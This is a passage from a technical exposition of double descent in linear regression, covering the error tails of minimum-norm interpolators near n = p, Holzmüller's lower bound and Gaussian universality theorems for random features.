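They also work out when the fit is better than always predicting zero, which has excess risk ‖β‖². Write S for the signal-to-noise ratio ‖β‖²/σ². Below the threshold, least squares is better only if γ < S/(S + 1). Above it, the minimum-norm fit is better only if S > 1 and γ > S/(S − 1). With S = 5, the fit is therefore worse than predicting zero when there are between 0.8 and 1.2 samples per feature. When S > 1, the excess risk above the threshold has a local minimum at γ = √S/(√S − 1). For S = 5, this is at γ of about 1.81, where the excess risk is about 3.5σ²,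 compared with 5σ² for predicting zero.

The limits are poor approximations when n and p differ by only a few. For p = 100 and n = 110, the limiting formula gives 10σ², while the exact mean is 11.1σ². At n = 102 the formula gives 50σ² and the exact mean is 100σ². At n = 101 the formula gives 100σ², but the exact mean is infinite.

### Mean and typical error at the threshold

With Gaussian features and p within one of n, a random training set gives a finite noise-induced error with probability one, even though the mean error is infinite. The mean is infinite because rare training sets can produce arbitrarily large errors.

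When n and p differ by exactly one, the distribution of the smallest singular value takes only a line or two to derive. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, quote the joint density of the eigenvalues for Gaussian features. In terms of the squared singular values tₖ = sₖ², it is proportional to the product of all the factors

tₖ^((|n−p|−1)/2) · e^(−tₖ/2)

multiplied by the product of all the differences |tᵢ − tₖ|. If |n − p| = 1, the power of tₖ is zero and that factor disappears. Increasing every tₖ by the same amount c then leaves the differences unchanged and multiplies the density by e^(−qc/2), where q is the smaller of n and p. So the smallest squared singular value exceeds c with probability e^(−qc/2).

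For p = 100 and n = 101, the largest term in Σ 1/sₖ² therefore has a median of about 72. It exceeds 475 in one training set out of ten, about 5,000 in one out of a hundred, and about 50,000 in one out of a thousand. Each tenfold drop in probability comes with a tenfold rise in size, so each step adds about the same amount to the mean. The mean is infinite because there are infinitely many steps.

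At n = p the rare values are even more extreme, but the typical error is again of order σ²n. The lower bound follows from the distances. Each dⱼ² now has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality their sum is at most 2n in at least half of all training sets. In those training sets, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that Σ 1/dⱼ² is at least n²/(2n) = n/2, so the error is at least σ²n/2.

For the other half, Zhu and Lu quote a bound that Rudelson and Vershynin proved in 2009. For a square matrix, it implies that the smallest singular value falls below ε/(2√n) with probability at most a constant times ε, plus an exponentially small amount. So the smallest singular value is usually at least about n^(−1/2), and its term in the sum is at most of order n. The other small singular values are roughly evenly spaced multiples of n^(−1/2), so their terms shrink like n/4, n/9, n/16, and the sum is still of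 order n.

With 100 features, a typical run at the threshold n = p has a noise-induced error in the tens or hundreds of σ², and with 10,000 features the error is about a hundred times larger. The average error over runs with independent training sets does not converge at the threshold. It tends to grow in proportion to the number of runs, because the single worst run dominates. The median is stable, so it is the better choice for plotting simulated curves near the peak.

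### How often very large errors occur

Zhu and Lu extend this calculation to other feature distributions and to any gap between n and p. They set the noise variance to 1 and average the excess risk over the label noise and over random true coefficients with no preferred direction. The resulting risk R depends only on the training features. It equals a fixed bias b plus Σ 1/sₖ². For fixed n and p, they prove that there are positive constants c and C such that, for all large x,

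c · x^(−(|p−n|+1)/2) ≤ P(R > b + x) ≤ C · x^(−(|p−n|+1)/2)

The exponent comes from the distances dⱼ. The risk is large only when one sample, or one column if n > p, lies very close to the span of the others. Its component orthogonal to that span has k = |p − n| + 1 dimensions, so the probability that this component is shorter than a small length r is proportional to r^k. A term 1/dⱼ² exceeds x when dⱼ < x^(−1/2), which for large x has probability proportional to x^(−k/2).

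This agrees with the infinite means for Gaussian features. A quantity whose tail falls as x^(−a) has a finite mean only if a > 1, which here requires |p − n| ≥ 2. In the borderline case |p − n| = 1, the tail is proportional to 1/x. The lower bound with an explicit constant shows that the mean diverges in this case, which an approximate exponent alone could not establish. A finite variance requires a > 2, so |p − n| ≥ 4, which also matches the Gaussian formula.

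The theorem requires the entries of X to be independent and identically distributed, with a density that is bounded and stays above some positive constant near zero. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace entries meet these conditions, so the infinite mean at the threshold is not specific to Gaussian features. The theorem does not cover binary or other discrete entries, or features that depend on one another, such as the outputs of a neural network.

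Zhu and Lu checked the exponents by simulation, with the smaller dimension equal to 6 and 200,000 random matrices for each case. For Gaussian entries, the fitted exponents were −0.495 for a gap of 0 (predicted −0.5), −1.014 for a gap of 1 (predicted −1), −2.105 for a gap of 3 (predicted −2) and −3.290 for a gap of 5 (predicted −3). The match is worst for the largest gap, where extreme values are so rare that 200,000 draws contain few of them. Uniform and Laplace entries gave a similar pattern. Among the matrices with the most extreme sums, the smallest eigenvalue's contribution typically made up almost the whole sum.

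The tail remains whichever exact fit is chosen. For p > n, every exact fit is the minimum-norm fit plus a vector perpendicular to the row space, so its error contains X⁺ε. Zhu and Lu conclude that, with whitened features, the risk of every linear interpolator is at least Σ 1/sₖ², so the lower bound on the tail applies to all of them.

### Ridge regression and large samples

In the proportional limit with γ ≠ 1, the risk R of the minimum-norm fit concentrates around its limiting value r*. Zhu and Lu ask how fast the chance of exceeding r* by a fixed amount δ shrinks as n grows. Their answer is

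P(R > r* + δ) = exp(−(|1 − γ|/2 + o(1)) · n log n)

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as n grows. The leading rate does not depend on δ. For this result they also assume that the entries satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, a condition that forces their tails to be about as thin as Gaussian ones. Laplace entries fail it.

A large error is again most likely to come from a single small singular value. Away from the threshold, all nonzero singular values are usually of order √n, and each contributes about 1/n to the sum. If one of them drops to order 1, it contributes a fixed amount by itself. For that to happen, a sample or column with about |1 − γ|n free dimensions must have a component of length about 1 in those dimensions instead of about √n. The probability of this shrinks roughly like the volume of a ball of fixed radius in m = |1 − γ|n dimensions, which is about exp(−(m/2)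 log m).

Ridge regression prevents a single small eigenvalue from making the error large. Zhu and Lu minimise ‖y − Xb‖² + nλ‖b‖² with λ > 0 held fixed as n grows. The noise-induced contribution of a direction with eigenvalue u = s²/n is then u/(n(u + λ)²), which never exceeds 1/(4λn), however small u is. Raising the total by a fixed amount therefore requires a sizeable fraction of all the eigenvalues to shift at once, which has probability at most exp(−cn²), where c > 0 depends on λ and δ. For Gaussian features, the error of the minimum-norm fit has a heavy upper tail, but unusually low errors are equally rare because no single direction can lower the sum by much.

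The gap between n log n and n² has little practical effect far from the threshold. With n = 100 and p = 200, the leading term for the minimum-norm fit is about e^(−230). Lower-order corrections may change that figure by many orders of magnitude, but nobody would expect to meet such a training set in practice. The heavy tail matters when n and p differ by only a few. At p = 100 and n = 102, the chance of exceeding a large error x falls only as x^(−1.5), so an error ten times larger is about 32 times rarer. A fixed ridge penalty bounds the noise-induced part of that error. With σ² = 1 and whitened features, this part is at most p/(4λn), or about 25 for λ = 0.01.

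## A lower bound that holds for almost any feature distribution

The exact averages for Gaussian features, and the limits that extend them, require independent features, at least after whitening. Features used in practice are rarely independent, even then. The powers t, t², t³ of one measurement depend on each other completely, and so do the outputs of a neural network with few inputs. Holzmüller proved that label noise still produces a peak at n = p for nearly all such features. The theorem gives a lower bound on the noise-induced error that depends only on n, p and the noise level.

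### The theorem

The training samples are independent draws from one distribution. In this section Σ is the second-moment matrix E[xxᵀ], which equals the covariance matrix if the features have mean zero. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The labels have finite variance.
- At every input, the label noise has variance at least σ².
- The features have finite second moments, so Σ exists.
- Σ is invertible, which means that no feature is a fixed linear combination of the others.
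- The feature matrix X has full rank with probability one.

The noise-induced error of the minimum-norm fit, averaged over training sets, is then at least

σ²n/(p + 1 − n) for p ≥ n

σ²p/(n + 1 − p) for p ≤ n

At n = p, both expressions equal σ²n. The bias can only add to the error, so the bound also applies to the average excess risk, whatever the target function. With 1,000 samples and 1,000 features, the average excess risk is at least 1,000σ². Always predicting zero would do better whenever the mean square of the target function is below 1,000σ².

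### Proof for p ≥ n

Let aⱼ be column j of X⁺, which is the coefficient vector of the minimum-norm fit when label j is 1 and the other labels are 0. For fixed training features, the noise-induced error is at least σ² Σⱼ aⱼᵀΣaⱼ, which is σ² times the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors Σ^(1/2)aⱼ.

We whiten the features by replacing each x with w = Σ^(−1/2)x, so X becomes W = XΣ^(−1/2). Because W·Σ^(1/2)aⱼ = Xaⱼ, the vector Σ^(1/2)aⱼ fits the same labels in the whitened features, so it is at least as long as the shortest vector that fits them. By the argument behind the distance identity, that shortest vector has length 1/dⱼ, where dⱼ is the distance from wⱼ to the span of the other whitened samples. The noise-induced error is therefore at least σ² Σⱼ 1/dⱼ².

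The average of dⱼ² is p + 1 − n, the same as for independent features. There are p + 1 − n dimensions perpendicular to the other n − 1 samples. Each adds 1 to the average, because sample j is independent of the other samples and whitened features have mean square 1 along every direction, whatever the shape of their distribution.

The last step uses Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, and 1/t is convex, so 1/dⱼ² averages at least 1/(p + 1 − n). Summing over the n samples gives the bound.

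The average of dⱼ² also limits how much a few unlucky training sets can contribute to the bound. By the same argument as for Gaussian features at n = p, the noise-induced error is at least a tenth of the bound in at least 90% of training sets. With n = p = 100, the error in those training sets is at least 10σ².

### The side with more samples than features

The October 2020 preprint of Holzmüller's paper had a much weaker bound for p ≤ n, namely σ²p/n. It grows only to σ², so it does not show that the error rises to a peak as p approaches n from below. At p = 100 and n = 110, it gives 0.91σ², while the exact Gaussian average is 11.1σ². The weaker bound comes from applying Jensen's inequality to the inverse of the whole sample second-moment matrix, which does not account for how much the matrix's smallest eigenvalues fluctuate.

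Later versions adapt a stronger bound from *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019). This bound gives 9.1σ² in the same example. The proof uses each sample's leverage, which is how much its fitted value changes when its label increases by one unit. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and in a full-rank regression with at least as many samples as features, the leverages sum to p.

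Take a new input x. For fixed training features and noise of variance σ², the noise gives the prediction at x a variance of σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. If h is the leverage that x would have after joining the training set, the Sherman–Morrison formula for updating an inverse matrix gives

xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x = h/(1 − h)

The n + 1 samples are interchangeable and their leverages sum to p, so h averages p/(n + 1). The function h/(1 − h) is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least p/(n + 1 − p), its value at h = p/(n + 1).

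This proof also shows which features give errors above the bound. Suppose n = 300 and p = 100. If every sample had a leverage h of about 1/3, the noise-induced error would be about 0.5σ², close to the bound. Suppose instead that the features are independent Gaussians, but each sample's whole feature vector is multiplied by either 1.41 or 0.01, with equal probability. The second moments hardly change, but the larger samples now have a leverage of about 2/3 and the smaller ones almost none, so in effect only half of the samples determine the fit. The average of h/(1 − h) is now about 1, which doubles the error to about σ².

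Mourtada proves a stronger result about all estimators. If n ≥ p, X has full rank with probability one, and the true coefficients are unrestricted, then no estimator has a smaller worst-case excess risk than least squares. The lower bound p/(n + 1 − p) therefore applies to the worst-case excess risk of every method, including ridge regression. A method can avoid the peak only by doing well for some coefficient vectors and worse for others, as ridge regression does when it favours small coefficients. For n < p, every estimator has infinite worst-case risk, because β can have an arbitrarily large component in a direction orthogonal to every observed feature vector.

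### How close the bound is to the truth

The table compares the bound with the exact averages for independent Gaussian features with unit variance, for p = 100 and σ² = 1.

| n | Lower bound | Gaussian average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 98 | 32.7 | 98 |
| 100 | 100 | infinite |
| 102 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 110 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

For Gaussian features, the average of 1/dⱼ² is 1/(p − n − 1), while the bound uses 1/(p + 1 − n). The difference matters only near the threshold, where p − n is small. It comes from Jensen's inequality, which is exact only if the distances dⱼ never vary.

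In the proportional limit, the bound has the same limit as the average noise-induced error for independent Gaussian features of equal variance. So no feature distribution that satisfies the theorem's assumptions can have a smaller average error than these Gaussian features in the limit. At finite size, some distributions can have a slightly smaller one. For example, if the feature vectors have a fixed length and a uniformly random direction, the average at p = 100 and n = 90 is 9.8σ², compared with 10σ² for Gaussian features.

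For other features, the noise-induced error can be far above the bound. When p > n, the whitening step in the proof discards the extra error from unequal feature variances. In the previous section's example with 50 strong and 50 weak features, the error at n = 50 was about 5.05σ², while the bound is only 0.98σ². The theorem therefore sets a minimum height for the peak at n = p but does not rule out peaks elsewhere.

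### Which features satisfy the assumptions

The full-rank condition is usually the hardest of the five to check. It holds if every fixed hyperplane through the origin has probability zero under the feature distribution. Each new sample then falls outside the span of the earlier ones with probability one, until the samples span all p dimensions. The hyperplane condition also makes Σ invertible, because a singular Σ would confine the features to a hyperplane.

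Holzmüller uses this to cover analytic features, meaning features that equal a convergent power series around every point. Suppose the inputs have a density and the p features are linearly independent analytic functions of the input. The feature vector lies on a given hyperplane only when a fixed linear combination of the features equals zero. If this had positive probability, the combination would be zero on a set of positive volume. An analytic function with that property is zero everywhere, which would contradict linear independence, so every hyperplane has probability zero.

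The powers 1, t, …, t^(p−1) of a single random number t are a simple example. If the n ≤ p sampled values of t are distinct, a polynomial of degree p − 1 can match any outputs at those values, so X has full rank. The theorem then applies if t has a density and enough finite moments. The features therefore need not be independent, and the input can have fewer dimensions than there are features.

Polynomial features and random Fourier features (cosines of random linear functions of the input) satisfy the assumptions when the inputs have a density and suitable moments. So do the outputs of deep networks with random weights and analytic activation functions such as the sigmoid, tanh, softplus or GELU. For these networks, the theorem applies to almost every fixed draw of the weights. The earlier layers can be narrow, because even if a network compresses its input to a single number and applies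 p random tanh units to it, the p outputs are still linearly independent functions.

This argument does not cover ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, because they can be zero on a whole region without being zero everywhere. In a region where no unit switches on or off, every feature is a linear function of the d raw inputs plus a constant, so the feature vectors there span at most d + 1 dimensions. If d + 2 training inputs fall in one such region (three when d = 1), their feature vectors are linearly dependent. For n ≤ p, X then has less than full rank, and the theorem does not apply.

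Discrete features can also violate the condition, and Holzmüller gives a discrete counterexample in which the bound fails. One-hot features, which mark membership in one of p categories with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, illustrate this. With p = 100 equally likely categories and n = 100 samples, some categories will almost certainly appear more than once and others not at all. The minimum-norm fit predicts the average label for each category in the training set and zero for the rest. Its noise-induced error averages about 0.49σ², whereas the formula would give 100σ². The fit also has error from bias, because a typical training set is missing about 37 of the categories.

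Some violations of the full-rank assumption barely weaken the bound. If X has full rank with probability q instead of 1, the proof for p ≥ n still works when restricted to the full-rank training sets, and it gives q² times the original bound. For one-hot features with n = p = 100, q is about 10⁻⁴², so the bound is almost zero. For large matrices of independent random signs, q is very close to 1, so the bound is almost unchanged even though the features are discrete. A ReLU network with many raw inputs may behave similarly, because many training inputs rarely fall in the same linear region.

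### Redundant features

If some features are fixed linear combinations of others, Σ is not invertible and the theorem does not apply directly. Holzmüller shows that the rank r of Σ then replaces p. With probability one, all the feature vectors lie in an r-dimensional subspace. The minimum-norm coefficient vector is a linear combination of the training feature vectors, so it lies in that subspace too. Describing both with r perpendicular coordinates changes neither the predictions nor the coefficient norm. If these coordinates satisfy the full-rank condition, the bound holds with r in place of p and is largest at n = r.

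For example, a model might use 1,000 random features of the form (aᵀx + c)², where x has 10 components. Each feature is a quadratic polynomial in 10 variables, and such polynomials form a 66-dimensional space. The peak therefore occurs at n = 66, even though the model has 1,000 coefficients, and adding more random features of this kind would not move it.

A feature lowers r only if it is an exact linear combination of the others. One that differs from such a combination by a millionth still adds a full dimension to r, and so affects where the peak falls under the theorem. Software may treat such a small difference as zero, in which case the fit uses a lower rank.

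### Every exact interpolator

When p > n and the target is linear, the coefficient error β̂ − β of every exact fit must reproduce the label noise on the training set, so it always includes the term X⁺ε. Zhu and Lu's lower bound from the previous section follows from this. With whitened features, the excess risk of every exact fit, averaged over the noise, is at least σ² Σ 1/sₖ².

This result holds for every fixed β and also covers methods that make random choices or depend nonlinearly on the labels, such as picking the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. The same bound would apply even to a method that knew β. With whitened features, its best estimate would be β̂ = β + X⁺ε, which removes the bias but keeps all the error caused by noise.

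Zhu and Lu state the result for new inputs whose second-moment matrix is the identity. The whitening step in Holzmüller's proof extends it to any invertible Σ, because multiplying the whitened feature matrix by Σ^(1/2)(β̂ − β) gives ε. Under the theorem's assumptions, every exact linear interpolator therefore has an average excess risk of at least σ²n/(p + 1 − n). With 1,000 samples, this bound is about 9.9σ² for 1,100 features, σ² for 2,000 and 0.11σ² for 10,000. In a 2021 conference talk, Holzmüller summarized this as "Every interpolating linear model is sensitive to label noise around the interpolation threshold."

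To go below this bound, a method has to leave some training error. Ridge regression does so whenever its penalty is positive.

### Where the theorem gives no guarantee

The theorem sets a minimum for the average error but no maximum. For n = p = 100 the bound is 100σ², while Zhu and Lu's tail estimates imply an infinite average for independent entries with a suitable density. Upper bounds need stronger assumptions, and Mourtada proves one for whitened features whose probability of lying within a distance t of any hyperplane shrinks at least as fast as a power of t. The error is then at most a constant times σ²p/n once n is large enough relative to p. The constant is at least 130,000, so the result establishes the rate of decline but gives little information about the error on any particular dataset. With a further condition on the fourth moments of the features, the factor multiplying σ²p/n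 tends to 1 as p/n tends to zero.

The bound is also zero if the labels have no noise. The residuals of a nonlinear target can still produce a peak in that case, as the earlier cubic example showed, but the theorem does not cover them because they are a fixed function of the input. The theorem does cover the effect of information that the features discard, because it also applies with the feature vector as the input. The noise variance is then the variance of the label among inputs with the same features, so a noise-free label can count as noisy if the features leave out something that affects it.

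Finally, the feature map must not depend on the training samples used for the regression. The proof requires sample j to be independent of the span of the others, and this fails if the same samples were used to choose the feature map. Features from a network trained on separate data meet this condition. The theorem gives no guarantee for a readout fitted on the network's own training data.

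## Theorems that replace real features with Gaussian ones

Holzmüller's lower bound covers almost any feature distribution, but the actual error can be far above it. Universality theorems show that, as n and p grow, the error itself approaches its value for Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance matrix. This property is known as Gaussian equivalence. Most of these theorems either require a ridge penalty at the threshold n = p or exclude the threshold. A separate result about the smallest singular value applies to the unpenalised fit at n = p.

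### Why the covariance might be enough

Ridge regression shows the mechanism most simply. Let b minimise ‖y − Xb‖² + nλ‖b‖², and let H = XᵀX + nλI, where I is the identity matrix. Now add one sample with features x and label y₀, leaving the penalty as it was. The minimum of the training objective rises by exactly

(y₀ − xᵀb)² / (1 + xᵀH⁻¹x)

The new features therefore matter only through xᵀb, xᵀH⁻¹x and whatever determines the label.

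The old fit's prediction xᵀb is a sum of p terms, one per feature. If no small group of terms dominates and the features depend on each other only weakly, the central limit theorem makes this sum nearly Gaussian, so the mean and covariance of x determine the sum's distribution. The quadratic term xᵀH⁻¹x has mean tr(H⁻¹Σ), which depends only on the second moments of x, and the term stays close to that mean when many directions contribute to it.

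Some features don't satisfy the second condition. In the previous section's example, a random factor of 1.41 or 0.01 multiplied each sample's whole feature vector. The quadratic term then has two typical values, and neither is its average.

Both arguments also need x to be independent of b and H, so they fail for samples used in the fit. Beyond the threshold, the minimum-norm fit reproduces every training label exactly, whatever the features look like. Saeed and Montanari (2022) stress in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization* that fitted values on training samples generally have a non-Gaussian limit even when the features are Gaussian. A proof of universality therefore cannot rely on that limit being Gaussian.

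### Linear transforms of independent entries

The simplest class consists of features x = Σ^(1/2)z, where z has independent entries with mean zero and variance one, so whitening the features makes them independent. This class includes correlated features and features built from random signs. It also includes noisy linear mixtures of a few hidden variables, if the hidden variables and the noise have independent entries.

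For p > n, Hastie and colleagues show that the bias and variance of the minimum-norm fit stay close to formulas that depend only on σ², p/n, the eigenvalues of Σ and the components of β along Σ's eigenvectors. The variance formula is the approximation given earlier for correlated Gaussian features. For n > p, the excess risk has the same limit as for independent Gaussian features for any Σ whose eigenvalues stay above some positive constant, provided the entries of z are identically distributed with a finite fourth moment.

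The result for p > n holds at finite n. With probability at least 1 − Cn^(−D), the variance is within C/n^(1/7) of its formula, and the bias is within ‖β‖² times that amount of its own. D can be any constant, and C depends on D and on how extreme Σ and p/n are. The bound shrinks slowly, since n^(−1/7) is still 0.1 at ten million samples. Hastie and colleagues expect the true rate to be n^(−1/2) and nearly prove it for ridge regression, though their variance bound there also has a factor of 1/λ².

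### Features from one random layer

The outputs of a neural network layer usually stay dependent after whitening. To test whether this dependence matters, Hastie and colleagues pass inputs z with d independent standard Gaussian entries through a random layer. The features are x = φ(Wz), where W is a p × d matrix of independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/d and the activation function φ acts on each entry. They use squared error loss and let n, p and d grow in proportion.

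Some of these features can be completely determined by the others. If φ is quadratic, the first 2d features determine z and therefore all the rest. With d = 100 and p = 1,000, the first 200 features determine the remaining 800.

The first theorem covers "purely nonlinear" activations φ, which satisfy E[φ(G)] = 0 and E[Gφ(G)] = 0 for a standard Gaussian G and are scaled so that E[φ(G)²] = 1. An example, with rounded constants, is φ(t) = 1.66(|t| − 0.80). For γ > 1, the limiting variance is the same as for independent features, and so is the limiting bias when averaged over true coefficients with no preferred direction. Neither limit depends on the input dimension d, and simulations with n = 200 and d between 100 and 400 agreed with both.

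The explanation lies in the correlations. Expanding φ in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under a Gaussian distribution, gives the covariance of features i and j for fixed weights as roughly

Σₖ cₖ² (wᵢᵀwⱼ)ᵏ

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two weight vectors and cₖ is the coefficient of the degree-k polynomial. The constant and linear terms vanish for a purely nonlinear φ. Two random weight vectors have an inner product of about 1/√d, so what remains is of order 1/d. The features are strongly dependent but almost uncorrelated, and the limiting error reflects only the correlations.

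For an activation φ with a linear part, let c = E[Gφ(G)]². Hastie and colleagues prove that the variance has the same limit as for Gaussian features with covariance (1 − c)I + cWWᵀ, so φ affects the limit only through c.

### Random features and nonlinear targets

Mei and Montanari (2020) extend the analysis to the whole test error in *The generalization error of random features regression*. Their inputs x are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and the features are φ(θⱼᵀx/√d) with random weight vectors θⱼ on the same sphere. The target is a linear function of x plus a random nonlinear function with no preferred direction. They add the penalty (pλ/d)‖b‖² to the mean squared training error and keep λ > 0 fixed while n, p and d grow in proportion.

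The test error then has the same limit as if each feature were

μ₀ + μ₁ θⱼᵀx/√d + μ⋆ wⱼ

where the wⱼ are independent standard Gaussian variables and, for this Gaussian version, x is Gaussian too. The constants are μ₀ = E[φ(G)], μ₁ = E[Gφ(G)] and μ⋆² = E[φ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁². In effect, the theorem replaces the nonlinear part of the activation with independent noise. For a ReLU, μ₁² is 0.25 and μ⋆² is about 0.091, so about 27% of each feature's variance turns into noise.

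This replacement explains why test error can peak even when the labels have no noise. Suppose the label is a linear function of x. The features contain x only in noisy form, so no linear combination of them reproduces the label exactly. In the Gaussian version with ReLU constants and ten features per input dimension, the best combination leaves about 4% of the label's variance unexplained, and this remainder acts as label noise, just as omitted features do. If λ tends to zero after n, p and d have gone to infinity, both the bias and the variance diverge at p = n.

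The nonlinear part of the target also acts as noise, as in Rocks and Mehta's analysis. Mei and Montanari compared three targets with n = 300 and d = 100. One was linear with label noise of variance 0.5, and the other two each had a quadratic term of the same variance and no label noise. The three test-error curves nearly coincided. The theorem doesn't cover the quadratic targets, because it requires the nonlinear part to be random and these quadratic terms were fixed functions.

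### Replacing one sample at a time

A proof for squared loss can start from an explicit formula for the fit, but most other losses have no such formula. In *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, Hu and Lu (2020) prove Gaussian equivalence of the training and test error for smooth convex losses, including squared and logistic loss. They assume that the inputs and random weights are Gaussian, that the label depends on a single direction of the input, and that n, p and d again grow in proportion. The penalty must be strongly convex, which for ridge regression means λ > 0. The activation must be smooth and odd, which excludes ReLU, although their ReLU simulation with d = 200 and n = 600 also matched the Gaussian prediction.

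Their proof uses Lindeberg's method for proving the central limit theorem. It replaces the n samples of the real features, one by one, with samples of the equivalent Gaussian features, and bounds how much each replacement changes the minimum of the training objective, divided by p.

A single sample contributes about 1/p to this quantity. If every replacement changed it by that much in the same direction, n replacements could add up to a constant, because n is proportional to p. The proof therefore has to show that the two versions of a sample have nearly the same average effect:

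1. Leave out sample k and fit the remaining ones. The fit is independent of both versions of sample k.
2. Add either version back. Up to a small error, its effect depends only on the left-out fit's prediction for it and on a quadratic term. For squared loss, this effect is the formula for adding a sample given above.
3. The quadratic term is close to the same constant for both versions.
4. A central limit theorem shows that the prediction is nearly Gaussian for both versions, jointly with the input component that determines the label. This step requires that no single coefficient be too large.

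The average effects then differ by at most about p^(−3/2), up to powers of log p. Over n replacements, these differences add up to at most about p^(−1/2), again up to powers of log p, which goes to zero as p grows.

This proves the result for the training objective. To extend it to the test error, Hu and Lu add τbᵀΣb to the objective, where τ is small. The derivative of the minimum with respect to τ at τ = 0 is bᵀΣb for the fitted b, which is the mean squared prediction when the features have mean zero. A similar extra term gives the alignment of the fit with the true direction, and these two quantities determine the test error. The proof also uses slightly negative τ, which makes the added term concave. The ridge penalty keeps the objective convex, but only for |τ| up to a multiple of λ, so the allowed range shrinks to zero as λ does. Hu and Lu also have to assume that the limiting minimum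 is differentiable at τ = 0.

### Losses that are not convex

Saeed and Montanari drop the convexity requirement. Their main result is that the minimum training loss has the same limit for real and Gaussian features when n and p grow in proportion. The features need thin, Gaussian-like tails, and the minimum must be taken over a bounded set of coefficient vectors b for which xᵀb is nearly Gaussian. If the features are independent, this means every coefficient must tend to zero. A vector whose only nonzero coefficient is 1 violates the condition, because its predictions on ±1 features are exactly ±1. They describe the condition as essentially necessary.

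A nonconvex loss can have several far-apart minimisers, so replacing one sample may move the best fit a long way. Their proof instead bounds the change in a smoothed version of the minimum loss, which avoids tracking the fit. It moves gradually from the Gaussian matrix G to the real features X, using the mixed features sin(t)X + cos(t)G as t goes from 0 to π/2. If the features have mean zero, the covariance stays the same along this path because sin²t + cos²t = 1.

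The theorem applies to random features and to the features from linearising a two-layer network around its random initial weights. Saeed and Montanari also prove that the test error is universal under additional conditions.

### Beyond linear scaling

In all the random-feature results so far, n and p are fixed multiples of the input dimension d, so the nonlinear part of the target acts as noise. For example, a quadratic function of 100 inputs has 5,050 second-degree terms, far too many to estimate from a few hundred samples.

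Mei and Montanari cite a 2019 result by Ghorbani and colleagues that, with unlimited samples and p well inside the range from dᵏ to dᵏ⁺¹, random features can fit only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree k. The same holds with unlimited features and n well inside that range. Once n and p both exceed d² by enough, the fit can learn the quadratic part of the target, so a Gaussian version that treats that part as noise gives the wrong error.

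In the 2022 version of their paper, Hastie and colleagues said it was an open question how far universality extends beyond proportional growth. In 2024, Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz computed the test error of random-feature ridge regression with inputs on a sphere, for n and p growing as any fixed powers of d. They again found double descent, with the peak at n = p.

Hastie and colleagues do not expect universality to hold for low-dimensional inputs, because the proof for the random layer relies on the random weight vectors being nearly perpendicular.

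### Random labels and the training loss

Real data often form clusters, which a single Gaussian distribution cannot represent. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, study mixtures of Gaussian clusters whose labels are ±1 at random, independent of the features. For ridge regression with a vanishing penalty, they prove that the training loss, half the mean squared error, tends to

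½(1 − p/n)₊

where the subscript means that negative values count as zero. The means, covariances and sizes of the clusters make no difference.

This result concerns training loss, not test error. For n > p, the least-squares residual is the part of the label vector orthogonal to the column space of X. It lies in a space of n − p dimensions, and random ±1 labels have mean square 1 along each of them. The average training loss is therefore exactly ½(1 − p/n) for every full-rank feature matrix, Gaussian or not, whatever its singular values.

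Two kinds of features can give the same training loss but different test errors. The randomly rescaled features from the previous section form a mixture of two Gaussian clusters centred at zero. With n = 300 and p = 100, these features and ordinary independent Gaussian ones both give an average training loss of 1/3, but the test error caused by noise is about twice as large for the rescaled ones.

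With a positive penalty, the training loss does depend on the spectrum. Gerace and colleagues minimise the loss plus (λ/2)‖b‖². Averaged over random labels, the minimum of this objective is

(1/2n) Σₖ λ/(λ + sₖ²/n)

where the sum runs over all n directions of the label vector, and sₖ is zero for directions that the features cannot reach. A tiny singular value adds at most 1/(2n) to this sum, whereas it can dominate the test error of the unpenalised fit.

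Gerace and colleagues prove that if all clusters share one covariance matrix, the limiting training loss is that of a single Gaussian cluster with this covariance, for any convex loss with the usual symmetry between the two labels. They also measured the training loss on three image datasets after applying random features or a fixed wavelet transform, and the Gaussian predictions matched it closely. With squared loss and almost no penalty, the match shows little more than that the feature matrices had full rank. The match at larger penalties is better evidence because it shows that the Gaussian model reproduces an average over the spectrum, though it still does not test the smallest singular values.

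### How close the theorems come to n = p

The table lists the condition that matters near the threshold for each result.

| Result | Quantity | Loss and penalty | At n = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastie and colleagues, Σ^(1/2)z | Bias and variance | Squared, no penalty | Excluded: p/n must stay a fixed distance from 1 |
| Hastie and colleagues, independent entries | Excess risk | Squared, fixed λ > 0 | Covered |
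| Hastie and colleagues, random layer | Variance, and in some cases bias | Squared, λ → 0 after n → ∞ | Excluded |
| Mei and Montanari | Test error | Squared, fixed λ > 0 | Covered |
| Hu and Lu | Training and test error | Convex, fixed λ > 0 | Covered |
| Saeed and Montanari | Minimum training loss | General, bounded coefficients | Covered only while the coefficients stay bounded |
| Gerace and colleagues | Training loss | Squared, λ → 0 after n → ∞ | Covered, but not for test error |

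None of these theorems gives the test error of the unpenalised fit at n = p. Saeed and Montanari's theorem restricts the coefficients to a bounded set, but the fit's squared coefficient norm at n = p is typically of order σ²n, which exceeds any fixed bound as n grows.

The limiting formula σ²γ/(1 − γ) comes from letting n go to infinity at a fixed γ. It diverges when γ is then moved toward 1, which is a different situation from a dataset with n = p. At any fixed γ other than 1, each term 1/sₖ² is at most of order 1/n, and the randomness averages out.

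At n = p, the largest term is typically of order n, as large as the rest of the sum combined. One random singular value therefore accounts for a sizeable share of the error, and the error divided by n does not converge to a constant as n grows.

Ridge regression minimizes (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖². When the entries of X are independent with unit variance, the result of Hastie and colleagues gives a noise-induced error at γ = 1 of about σ²/(2√λ) for small λ. The exact limit is 4.5σ² for λ = 0.01 and 49.5σ² for λ = 0.0001. These limits are the same for Gaussian entries, random signs and any other such entries with a finite moment of order slightly above four.

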